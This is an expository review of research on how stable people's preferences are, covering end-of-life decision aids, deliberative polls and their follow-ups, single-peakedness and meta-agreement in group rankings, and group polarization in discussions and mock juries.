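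Few trials of decision aids have measured whether patients repeat their choices. One exception is the heart pump trial, which asked patients about their values and preferred treatment at the start, after one month and after six months. Patients who had the aid gained 5.5 percentage points more on a knowledge test than the others right after the teaching session, but the two groups scored about the same at one month and six months.

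Knoepke and colleagues tracked each patient's answers but mostly analysed the whole sample together, so these figures don't show the effect of the aid. In the first month, 28% of patients moved their mark on the line by at least two points, and 18% changed their answer about which treatment they preferred. The most common change was from "unsure" to wanting the pump, which looks more like reaching a decision than wavering. Patients whose values changed were about twice as likely to change their preferred treatment as those whose values did not (30% against 14%).

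Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed research on whether advance care planning affects such changes. In advance care planning, people think about and record the care they would want if they became too ill to say. Murali and colleagues defined it broadly enough to include the heart pump aid. They cited three randomized studies in which planning had no significant effect on whether patients changed their preferences. These studies came from only two trials, both in heart failure. Two analysed the same trial in Singapore, one looking at life-sustaining treatment and the other at where patients wanted to die, and the third was Knoepke and colleagues' study.

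The heart pump trial's result is also hard to interpret because patients first answered before using the aid. A patient who learned something, changed her mind and then kept her new preference therefore counts as unstable. An aid could cause more change at the start but make later answers more stable, and the two effects might cancel out.

### Observational evidence from patients near the end of life

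Many more studies have followed patients without assigning them to an aid. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) reviewed such studies in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* because advance directives, which record a person's wishes about future care, are useful only if those wishes last. According to Murali and colleagues, the review found that preferences were generally stable, and more so among people who had done advance care planning. Murali and colleagues object that most of the early studies asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

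People with settled views are probably more willing to write them down, so planning may not be the cause of that greater stability. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), a six-year Dutch study, cannot separate the two explanations by itself because its participants already had directives. Later evidence is also less favourable to planning. Murali and colleagues found two studies of patients with existing plans. One linked having a plan to more changes in where patients wanted to die, and the other found no connection.

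Individual studies give an idea of how often people change their minds:

| Study | People | Time | Share whose answers stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* | 104 patients | One month | 81% |
| The same study | The same patients | Up to three months | 68% |
| *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) | 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, Spain | 18 months | 86% |
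| *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* | Frail older people, 82 at the start | 24 weeks | 61% for the importance of extending life, 80% or more for five other aims |

Some of the agreement in these percentages would be expected by chance, and kappa corrects for this. The cancer patients were almost evenly divided between wanting care to prolong life and care for comfort, so about half would have given matching answers by chance. The 81% whose answers matched at one month therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Among the heart pump patients, 82% repeated their preferred treatment, but most had wanted the pump from the start. If the shares preferring each treatment stayed the same, about 66% would have matched by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.5.

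Murali and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Auriemma and colleagues. They reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, covering 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with a rise of seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

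But they counted a patient as unstable after any change at all, so more patients will count as unstable when they are asked more often, even if nobody's views change. If everyone has a fixed preference between two treatments but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for the kidney choices, 18% of people will have changed their answer after two rounds. After seven rounds, the most in any of the studies, 52% will have changed it at least once. The link between instability and the number of rounds therefore doesn't by itself show that wishes change more than the earlier reviews supposed.

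Some of the changes do seem to have causes, since several studies linked them to patients' health, distress or understanding of their prognosis. A patient who learns that her cancer is incurable may have good reason to want different care, and an aid that made her repeat her earlier answer would serve her badly.

Researchers may already have some of the data for a better test. Murali and colleagues used only the control groups from two randomized trials of decision aids, one for patients with advanced cancer and one for people who might receive a kidney transplant, to see how preferences change without an aid. Comparing changes in each patient's preferences between the control and aid groups would show whether the aids made patients more or less likely to change their minds. Showing that the preferences patients stated after using an aid were more stable would also require measuring them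 at least twice after its use.

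## Deliberative polls and how long changed opinions last

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public fills in a questionnaire before and after a weekend of briefing, small-group discussion and expert panels. Unlike most trials of decision aids, some studies of these polls have questioned people twice after the event. Asking the same questions again months later shows whether the opinions people reached over the weekend have lasted.

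The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994. According to *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002), 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime.

### The design and its control groups

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps of a deliberative poll, the method that political scientist James Fishkin devised. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any briefing materials, which a committee of people with different political views checks for balance. The organisers then randomly assign participants to small groups with moderators, and each group agrees on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, participants answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. Unlike members of a citizens' jury, they do not have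 to agree on a recommendation, so they are under less pressure to go along with the group.

Where possible, the researchers also survey a control group at about the same times. Its members get no briefing and join no discussion. The effect of the event is then

effect = (change in participants' average) − (change in control group's average)

If a heatwave makes everyone keener on climate policy, this subtraction removes that effect, along with the effect of practice. However, researchers usually recruit the two groups separately, so the groups may differ from the start. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, describes a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, as the first that researchers evaluated with random assignment.

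### America in One Room

The most thorough follow-up is of America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and a control group of 844 people rated the same proposals at home.

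Republicans and Democrats were extremely polarized on 26 of these proposals. At least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats the other, and most other party members with an opinion leaned the same way as their party's extreme. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26, while the control group hardly changed. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

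In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months later, during the presidential campaign and the pandemic. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column of the table below gives the difference between the first and last averages as a share of the shift over the weekend.

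| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of shift kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The overall averages understate how far people moved, because conservative participants tended to move left and liberal ones tended to move right. These movements had also largely reversed after ten months. The warmer feelings towards the other party had largely reversed too, according to the researchers' summary for the educational website PolicyEd.

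After ten months, the effect on policy views had mostly gone. It appeared to vanish when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the whole period. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a brief on the study from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes the remaining difference as small but still significant.

This counts against the idea that deliberation stabilizes opinions. In the ten months between the end of the weekend and the follow-up, participants' average on immigration moved back by 0.84 points, while the control group's overall scores changed very little throughout the study. On average, then, participants' opinions were less stable over those ten months than the control group's. Averages can't show whether this was true of individuals, but Fishkin and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could compare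 how much each person's answers changed between the last two surveys in the two groups.

### Effects on voting

Participants and the control group still differed widely in how they intended to vote a year after the event. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group.

Some of this difference was probably there before the event. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants were already better educated than the control group and 0.33 points more liberal, a gap larger than the average shift over the weekend. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to estimate how people's background, party and earlier opinions of the candidates predicted their vote. Participants were still more likely to favour Biden than these estimates implied, especially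 if they had started slightly left of centre. In a separate analysis, the leftward shift over the weekend accounted for an increase of about two percentage points in the chance of voting for Biden, or six among people with middling scores.

The evidence on turnout is weaker. About 91% of participants named Biden or Trump, compared with 86% of the control group. But the share who said they would not vote or would choose another candidate was almost the same in the two groups, at 5.2% and 4.8%. Most of the difference arose because more people in the control group did not know or preferred not to answer.

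Participants were also more likely than the control group to follow the campaign, think their political opinions were worth listening to, and know which party controlled each house of Congress. Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening". It may be the most valuable result of the weekend, but someone can become more interested in politics without holding their view on immigration any more firmly.

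### Follow-ups of other events

Opinions seem to have lasted better after a later event in the series, held online and devoted to elections and voting rights. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study resurveyed more than 500 participants and a control group about three months later. Support for restoring the vote to people released from prison rose from 50% to 65% over the event, then fell to 58% by the follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for random ballot audits rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there.

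By the measure used in the table above, participants kept between 43% and all of each shift in the overall figures. However, the study describes only proposals on which the change was still significant after three months compared with the control group, so the results show that some changes can last three months, but not what share of them did. When asked whether people go back to their old opinions once they are home, the organisers of another event in the series, on climate and energy, answered "They do what you say to some degree" in Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*.

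EuroPolis provides a fuller set of results over a similar interval. In 2009, 348 people from across the European Union met for three days to discuss immigration and climate change. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders 2012) compares their answers from before, at the end of and after the event. Their average rating of how serious a problem immigration is rose from 5.35 out of 10 in April to 6.57 at the end of the event, then fell to 5.97 in August, so about half the rise remained. Their rating for climate change rose by a similar amount, and nearly all of that rise remained in August. Their tolerance towards immigrants continued to increase after they got home.

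Support for fighting climate change even at a cost to the economy shows why the control group matters. Participants' average rose from 5.87 to 6.65 and then fell to 6.32, a net gain of 0.45, or more than half the initial rise. The control group's average also rose by 0.24 between April and August, and subtracting this leaves an effect of only 0.21. When Sanders adjusted for people's initial views and backgrounds, the estimate was 0.37, so the result depends a good deal on how the two groups are compared.

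Participants in a Hungarian poll kept much less of their change in opinion. In *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015) followed 90 of the 108 people who had discussed unemployment and the European Union in Kaposvár in June 2008, and compared them after a year with 96 people who had been interested in the event but had not come. Answers to nine of the 20 questions had changed by the end of the weekend and can be traced a year later. Answers to six of those nine had gone back to about where they started. For example, the share who thought the government must provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17%, then rose to 43%.

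On two of the other three questions, the control group had moved in the same direction, so the event was probably not the cause. Only the change on the third, about how much tax the European Union should distribute, seemed to be a lasting effect. Lengyel and colleagues also credit the event with a lasting effect that shows only in comparison with the control group. After a year, participants were about as favourable to open markets as they had been at first, while the control group had become less favourable during the financial crisis. Discussion may have kept participants' opinions from changing, but this is one result out of 20 and could be due to chance.

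Lengyel and colleagues also added up how far each person's answers moved over the year, in either direction. The total did not differ significantly between participants and the control group. As in the heart pump trial, people first answered before the event, so the comparison does not test how stable opinions were afterwards.

*Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) describes a panel in Edmonton, Canada, that met for far longer than a deliberative poll lasts. Its members spent 42 hours over six Saturdays in 2012 discussing energy and climate policy, and then drafted recommendations for the city council. Their average support fell for two of five policies, measured on a four-point scale. Support for renewable energy fell from 3.69 to 3.40 and was 3.37 six months later. Support for public transport, cycling and walking fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and was 3.22 six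 months later.

These changes lasted in full, but they were only just statistically significant, with fewer than 50 people answering each question. The researchers also had no control group at the start and could compare the panel only with an opinion poll taken at the time of the follow-up, so they could not rule out that support for these policies had fallen across the whole city.

Averages hide more individual change in an Idaho study of energy options. Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011), in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, found few significant changes in average preferences, apart from a fall in support for nuclear power. Yet up to about 30% of participants changed their preferences substantially, right after the one-day event and over the following eight months. Hall and colleagues attribute some of the later changes to people's life circumstances.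 Ordinary inconsistency may explain others, since people in the coastal and kidney studies changed their answers without any discussion.

| Event | Time to follow-up | Participants who answered again | Comparison group | Change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroPolis, 2009 | About two months | All 348 in the analysis | 729 of an original 1,300 | Half or more on four measures |
| American poll on democratic reform | About three months | Not reported | Yes | 43% to all, on selected proposals |
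| Edmonton panel, 2012 | Six months | About 45 of 55 | One poll, at follow-up only | All, on the two policies that changed |
| Idaho energy poll | Eight months | 44 of 61 | Yes | Few average changes to keep |
| America in One Room, 2019 | Ten months | 491 of 523 | 844 at the start | A third, or little or none compared with the control group |
| Kaposvár, 2008 | One year | 90 of 108 | 96 people who had not attended | Three of nine changes, one due to the event |

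Opinion changes look more durable in the studies that followed up sooner, as they would if opinions drift back gradually. But the events also differed in subject, length and political setting, and most researchers asked about policy only once after participants had gone home. Surveying participants several times after the same event would show much better whether their opinions drift back gradually.

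The 2024 deliberative poll of young Americans involved 430 first-time voters, according to the Close Up Foundation (2024), one of the organisers. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes surveys of the participants before and after that year's election. Some opinion changes persisted, including stronger support for bipartisan energy policies. A similar event in July 2026, which the Hoover Institution helped to run, brought together another 400 first-time voters, who could be surveyed in the same way.

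### Whether it matters if people change back

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll is still a valid way to consult the public if participants later return to their earlier opinions. The poll is meant to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have considered the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. The researchers accept that the return to earlier opinions is a problem for anyone who hopes to make society as a whole more deliberative.

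Fishkin's argument works best for a decision that follows quickly and is hard to reverse. A verdict, for example, stands even if a juror later forgets the evidence. But governments rarely decide within days. The Edmonton panel finished in December 2012, the council received its report the following April, and in 2015 the council passed the energy strategy that the panel had influenced. Anyone relying on the argument needs to know whether considered opinions last at least that long.

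It is unknown how quickly the changes in opinion faded after America in One Room. A third of the average shift remained after ten months. If it faded by a constant proportion each month, half would have been left after about six months, which would be long enough for many decisions. However, most of it could also have disappeared within a week of participants getting home. A short survey two weeks after the event would distinguish between these possibilities.

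The reason people change back also matters. If they forgot what they had learned, their opinions at the end of the weekend were better informed, and a government has good reason to prefer those opinions. If they were swayed by the mood of the event, their later opinions may be the better guide.

Forgetting facts does not seem to be the whole explanation. In 2000, Danish citizens held a deliberative poll on whether to adopt the euro. The charity Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that they learned arguments on both sides and still knew more three months later. Yet Lengyel and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the Danish participants had moved partly back towards their first opinions. In Kaposvár, participants still knew more about legal rules and local industry after a year, although most of their opinions had reverted. People might remember an argument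 but find it less convincing than when someone made it to them in person.

Boulianne and colleagues suggest another possible reason why opinions lasted in Edmonton. Panel members were at first more supportive of most of the policies than the rest of the city. As they grew more cautious, their opinions moved closer to those of the people around them, so friends and news reports were likely to reinforce the change. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter campaign that divided the parties again. If this explanation is right, how long an opinion lasts may depend more on the people someone returns to than on how carefully they thought about it.

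Fishkin and colleagues found that policy views were more closely linked to voting among participants than in the control group. Of the three estimates of this difference, the largest was for the views people held ten months after the event and the smallest was for those they held at the end of the weekend. The estimates were fairly close, but they provide no evidence that people voted according to their considered opinions in particular.

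### Whether people notice that they have changed their minds

A cheaper way to study changes of opinion would be to ask participants whether they had changed their minds. Researchers in Finland tested this in two mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who meet to consider a public question. In the first, 135 people discussed nuclear power for a day in 2006, and in the second, 207 people discussed immigration for two days in 2012. Participants answered policy questions before and after the event, and said whether their position had changed.

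More than 70% of participants in each mini-public said that their position had not changed. In the nuclear power mini-public, these participants had switched sides on an average of 1.8 of eight policy questions, compared with 2.8 among those who said they had changed. In the immigration mini-public, the averages were 1.9 and 3.1 of 14 questions. People therefore had some awareness of switching sides, but the correlation between saying they had changed and having switched sides was only about 0.2 in both events. Those who had moved further towards the extreme they already favoured were, if anything, more likely to say that their position was the same.

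The researchers had expected people to notice more of the changes in their opinions when they wrote a joint statement or talked with opponents, since both should make them examine their own views, but found no sign of either effect. Some of the mismatch between measured and reported changes may come from the policy questions. A person who wavers between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" will sometimes switch sides by chance, and is right to say that nothing important has changed.

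A year after the event in Kaposvár, participants gave it less credit for improving their knowledge of employment and the European Union than they had at first. This change makes it harder to interpret studies that relied partly on people's own accounts of how discussion had affected them, such as those of the Norfolk and Suffolk Broads and of medical evidence in America.

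## Whether discussion gives a group's preferences a common structure

Whoever acts on the results of a deliberative poll has to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Majority voting can fail at this even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three voters rank three options from best to worst: the first x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option wins, a majority would prefer a different one, and the person who sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

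The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such cycles make the outcome of a democratic vote close to meaningless. Some political theorists reply that discussion makes cycles less likely, because it gives people a common way of seeing the choice even if they still disagree about what to choose.

### Single-peaked preferences

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that everyone likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Coal, natural gas and wind power, for example, run from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. To fit this line, someone who likes coal best must rank gas second and wind last, while someone who likes gas best can rank either of the others second. People can disagree completely about the best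 option and still fit the line. The favourite of the median person, who has as many people on one side as on the other, then wins a majority vote against any alternative.

Large groups almost never fit a line perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come:

S = m ÷ n

Here n is the number of people in the group and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. Take 12 people, two holding each of the six possible rankings of x, y and z. On a line with y in the middle, the four people who rank y last do not fit, because a ranking that fits never puts the middle option last. The other eight fit, and no other line does better, so S is 8/12. If the two people who rank the options x, z, y switch to y, x, z, only two people still rank y last, and S rises to 10/12. Option y now beats each of the others by eight votes to four.

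A high value of S makes a cycle unlikely but does not rule it out. If 49 people rank the options x, y, z, another 49 rank them y, z, x, and three rank them z, x, y, then S is 98/101, but the majority preferences still form a cycle.

### Thirteen issues in nine deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared S before and after nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked three or more options. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. On average, S rose by 0.101. It rose by an average of 0.134 on the ten issues that the public had discussed less, and fell by an average of 0.006 on the three well-known issues. List and colleagues had expected this difference because people have already talked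 about well-known issues in everyday life.

All three well-known issues had three options, and the others had four or five. If nobody ranks two options as equal, S cannot fall below 2/3 with three options or 1/3 with four, so it had less room to rise on the well-known issues. But the difference remained when List and colleagues adjusted for the minimum possible S.

The results contradict the political theorist Ian Shapiro, who had supposed that preferences would become more single-peaked only as a by-product of agreement. List and colleagues measured agreement as, in effect, the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite. This chance rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

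The option that would have won a majority vote changed on eight of the 13 issues. In the Australian poll, for instance, it changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. It did not change among people who had answered the first survey but did not attend. Every issue had a majority winner both before and after the event, so none of these groups had a cycle over first place that discussion could have removed.

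Judging by the published figures, part of the rise in S may also have a simpler cause: some people had no clear preference at first and formed one during the event. In one Texas poll on electricity supply, only 149 of 232 participants had a single favourite at the start, compared with 224 at the end. The calculation of S includes all 232, so people who gave no usable ranking lower it. If none of the people without a single favourite fitted the line, S among the rest fell in this poll from 0.63 to 0.58. On the same assumption, the average rise across the ten less discussed issues was about 0.06 instead of 0.134. The assumption is probably too strict, because someone torn between two neighbouring options may still fit a line.

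For ten of the issues, participants had also answered factual questions. S rose by an average of 0.147 among those who scored highest at the end and by 0.052 among the rest, although the two groups had started at similar levels. List and colleagues use this result against Jonathan Aldred's suggestion that participants merely copy rankings from politicians they trust, which would require little learning. The evidence is suggestive at best, because people who pay close attention may both learn more facts and fill in their rankings more carefully, and an attentive person can learn a politician's ranking as easily as a fact.

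### The New Haven experiment

One of the nine polls, held around New Haven in March 2002, included a randomized experiment. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes how 133 residents met for a weekend to discuss whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses. The four options on tax were to leave each town in control, seek voluntary agreements, have the state offer incentives, or have the state require sharing.

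The researchers randomly assigned participants to 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday morning everyone returned to both issues. Participants ranked the options in surveys before the event, after the first session and at the end. By the second survey, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing materials and had the same chance to talk to friends beforehand. But each half had discussed only one of the issues at the event, so each served as a control group for the other.

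| Issue and order of discussion | S before the event | S after the first session | S at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, discussed first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tax sharing, discussed second | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport, discussed first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport, discussed second | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On tax sharing, S rose sharply in each half of the participants during the period when that half discussed the issue, and much less or not at all during the other period. The majority winner in each half also changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements during its discussion period. This is good evidence that the sessions themselves changed how the group's preferences fitted together. More complete rankings cannot explain much of the change, because 120 of the 132 people in the analysis already had a single favourite before the event. But each session combined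 small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The sessions made little difference on the airport issue. Farrar and colleagues note that the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing seven times. This fits the pattern in the other polls, though two issues are too few to show that publicity is the reason. The tax options also run naturally from no sharing to compulsory sharing, so participants may have found it unusually easy to place them on a common scale.

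### Whether people agree on what the choice is about

List explains these results by meta-agreement, in which people agree on what a choice is about without agreeing on what to choose. In this account, participants first settle on one dimension, such as the trade-off between cheap and clean energy. They then agree on where each option lies along it. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it.

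Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that arranging a group's preferences along a single line requires much more agreement than it seems to. If everyone cared only about clean energy and accepted the same facts, they would all agree on the ranking, with wind first and coal last. To disagree along a single line, people must recognise two opposing values, and every step towards one must be a step away from the other. They must also mean the same thing by the words they use and agree on what each option would do.

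Political arguments are often about these matters. For example, a libertarian, a conservative and a feminist may all favour gender equality but disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it. Ottonelli and Porello suggest that people could find it easier to agree on a ranking for different reasons than on a single way of describing the choice. They also object that meta-agreement reduces differences of outlook to a contest between two poles and makes anyone whose ranking does not fit look irrational.

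Aldred had raised a related objection, that two people may agree to judge haircuts by length even though one of them likes very short and very long hair and dislikes anything in between. Defenders of meta-agreement can answer that this person is judging by something else, such as how fashionable the haircut looks. But then nobody can tell whether people share a dimension until they see whether the rankings fit, which makes meta-agreement hard to test separately from the result it is supposed to explain.

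Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked in some other way, and they cite the New Haven experiment as apparent support, so they criticise the explanation more than the finding. S can also rise without the unanimity they consider implausible. At the end of the New Haven weekend, about a fifth of participants still did not fit the best line for tax sharing. But their doubts look well founded for choices that involve several unrelated aims. In two of the Texas polls, participants ranked five goals for electricity supply, including low cost, environmental quality and avoiding power cuts or adjusting output quickly. S rose in both polls, but only to 0.36 and 0.33, so about two-thirds of participants did not fit the best line after a weekend of discussion.

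### Simulated voters who compromise

In computer simulations, discussion can even create cycles. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that this tends to happen when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis that repeats part of their work, explains the procedure. Simulated voters take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every other voter adopts the ranking that minimises

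√(b × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from announced ranking)²)

The number b is the voter's bias toward their own ranking. At 0.5, voters weigh their own ranking and the one they have just heard equally, and at 1 they ignore other people. There are several ways to measure the distance between rankings, such as counting the pairs of options that two people order differently.

Sahrani ran the model with 51 voters and three options. When b was below about 0.73, no cycles remained after discussion. When b was between 0.73 and 0.85, one of the three distance measures produced cycles even in groups that had started without one. In these cases, the voters always ended up with just three different rankings, which is enough to form a cycle.

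Rafiee Rad and Roy also consider people who are indifferent between some options, as many of the Texans may have been. Majorities can then avoid cycles if preferences are "single-plateaued", which allows neighbouring options to tie for first place. The groups in their simulations tended to move towards such preferences, but Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that meta-agreement does not explain why.

Sahrani objects that the simulated voters only announce rankings and never give reasons or learn anything about the options, so the model leaves out the process meant to produce meta-agreement. In Sahrani's own model, voters also have beliefs about where each candidate stands on several policies, and they repeatedly average these beliefs with those of people they trust. This could reduce cycles and raise S. However, averaging brings beliefs together by design, so the model supports the claim that shared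 beliefs would help, but not that real discussion produces them. In the actual polls, none of the 13 issues ended in a cycle over first place, so participants may have been less stubborn than the voters who caused trouble in the simulations.

### Intersubjective consistency

S uses people's rankings but not their reasons for them. Niemeyer, whose distinction between reflection and deliberation Karimi adopted, developed a measure that uses both rankings and reasons. This measure, intersubjective consistency, is the degree to which people who agree on the underlying considerations also agree on how to rank the options.

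Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, calculated it for 19 forums. Each participant sorted about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, from the one they agreed with most to the one they agreed with least, and then ranked a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculated one correlation between their answers to the statements and another between their rankings of the options. The inconsistency of the pair is

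distance = |correlation on statements − correlation on options| ÷ √2

If two people have a correlation of 0.6 on the statements but −0.1 on the options, their distance is about 0.49. They see the issue similarly but want different things done about it. If two other people have a correlation of −0.4 on both, their distance is zero, because they disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about the issue. The researchers combine the distances for all pairs into an index that is near zero when the pattern looks random and rises as the distances shrink.

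One of the forums was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Jurors considered statements such as the claim that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options ranging from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen. At first, they agreed more about the statements than about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading claims by both environmental and development campaigners. During the jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

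The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice, so practice with the survey is unlikely to explain the gain there. The gain was larger in the group that first did exercises to build trust and agree on how to conduct the discussion. Across all the forums, such group-building made the biggest difference, especially on complex issues. But *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a follow-up that extends the analysis to 22 cases, reports that the forums that did group-building also tended to differ in their voting procedures, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

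These results need some caution because the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants, and those who completed both surveys may have been more engaged than the others. Correlations between rankings of five options are also very rough, since two people who rank at random will often have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. The index could therefore rise just because participants took more care over the ranking the second time.

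### Why a structured group can contain changeable people

S does not measure whether people keep the same preferences. If six people rank three options x, y, z after a discussion and six rank them z, y, x, everyone fits the same line and S is 1. If all 12 people have reversed their rankings a month later, S is still 1. The 12 people in the first example, with two holding each possible ranking, could give the same answers for years while S stayed at 8/12. Intersubjective consistency has the same limitation. If people change their views of the considerations and the options together, each pair of people can remain as consistent as before.

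A common structure can still make the group's decision more stable. When preferences are single-peaked, the winner depends only on the median person's favourite. Some people can switch to a neighbouring option without changing the result, as long as the median stays the same. This helps a government that needs one decision for the whole group, but not a doctor who needs to know a single patient's preferences.

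A common line might also help individuals repeat their answers, because they could work out most of a ranking from their favourite instead of remembering all of it. The New Haven data could provide a first test, since half the participants ranked the tax options after discussing them on Saturday morning and again on Sunday. Researchers could count how many gave the same ranking both times, although after only a day some people may have remembered their answers. Farrar and colleagues report only group results. Between Saturday and Sunday, this half's average attitude moved slightly further from local control, but S hardly changed.

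## Group polarization and conformity

Discussion may give people a shared way of seeing a choice, but it may also move them all to one side of it. In group polarization, a group moves further in the direction it already leaned after its members discuss an issue. For example, a group that mildly favours a carbon tax ends up strongly in favour. The legal scholar Sunstein (1999) called this tendency a "striking empirical regularity" in *The Law of Group Polarization*. If it is as common as Sunstein suggested, people's answers after a discussion depend heavily on whom they talked to.

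### How a group's average moves outward

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for group polarization. One is that members hear new arguments from each other, and most of these favour the side the group already leans towards. Suppose four people rate a tax from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Each starts at 5, adds a point for every argument they know in favour, and subtracts a point for every argument against. Two of them know two arguments in favour and one against, so they rate the tax 6. The other two know two in favour and none against, so they rate it 7, and the group's average is 6.5. Between them, they know four different arguments in favour and only one against. Once they have shared these, all four rate the tax 8, which is higher than anyone's first rating, even though nobody has given in to pressure or reasoned badly.

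The other mechanism is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they hear what others think. Someone who rated the tax 7 and thought this was unusually supportive may move to 8 after learning that others are almost as keen. If all four had simply conformed by settling on their average of 6.5, they would agree more, but the group would not have polarized.

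In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 6,232 statements that 617 participants from American colleges made in 116 online discussion groups. Where statements were on average one point more supportive of a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who had said nothing about the proposal moved by 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples, but whether a statement added anything new made no significant difference. The last result fits poorly with the argument-pool explanation, in which people move because they hear arguments that are new to them. However, the briefing materials may have changed people's opinions before they spoke, in which case their statements reflected the change instead of causing it.

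### Mock juries and money

Discussion can also make the amounts of money people choose less predictable. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The jurors first judged alone what punitive damages a defendant should pay, then discussed the case and reached a verdict together.

When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization predicts. When they set an amount in dollars, the jury's award was systematically higher than the amount its median member had favoured beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

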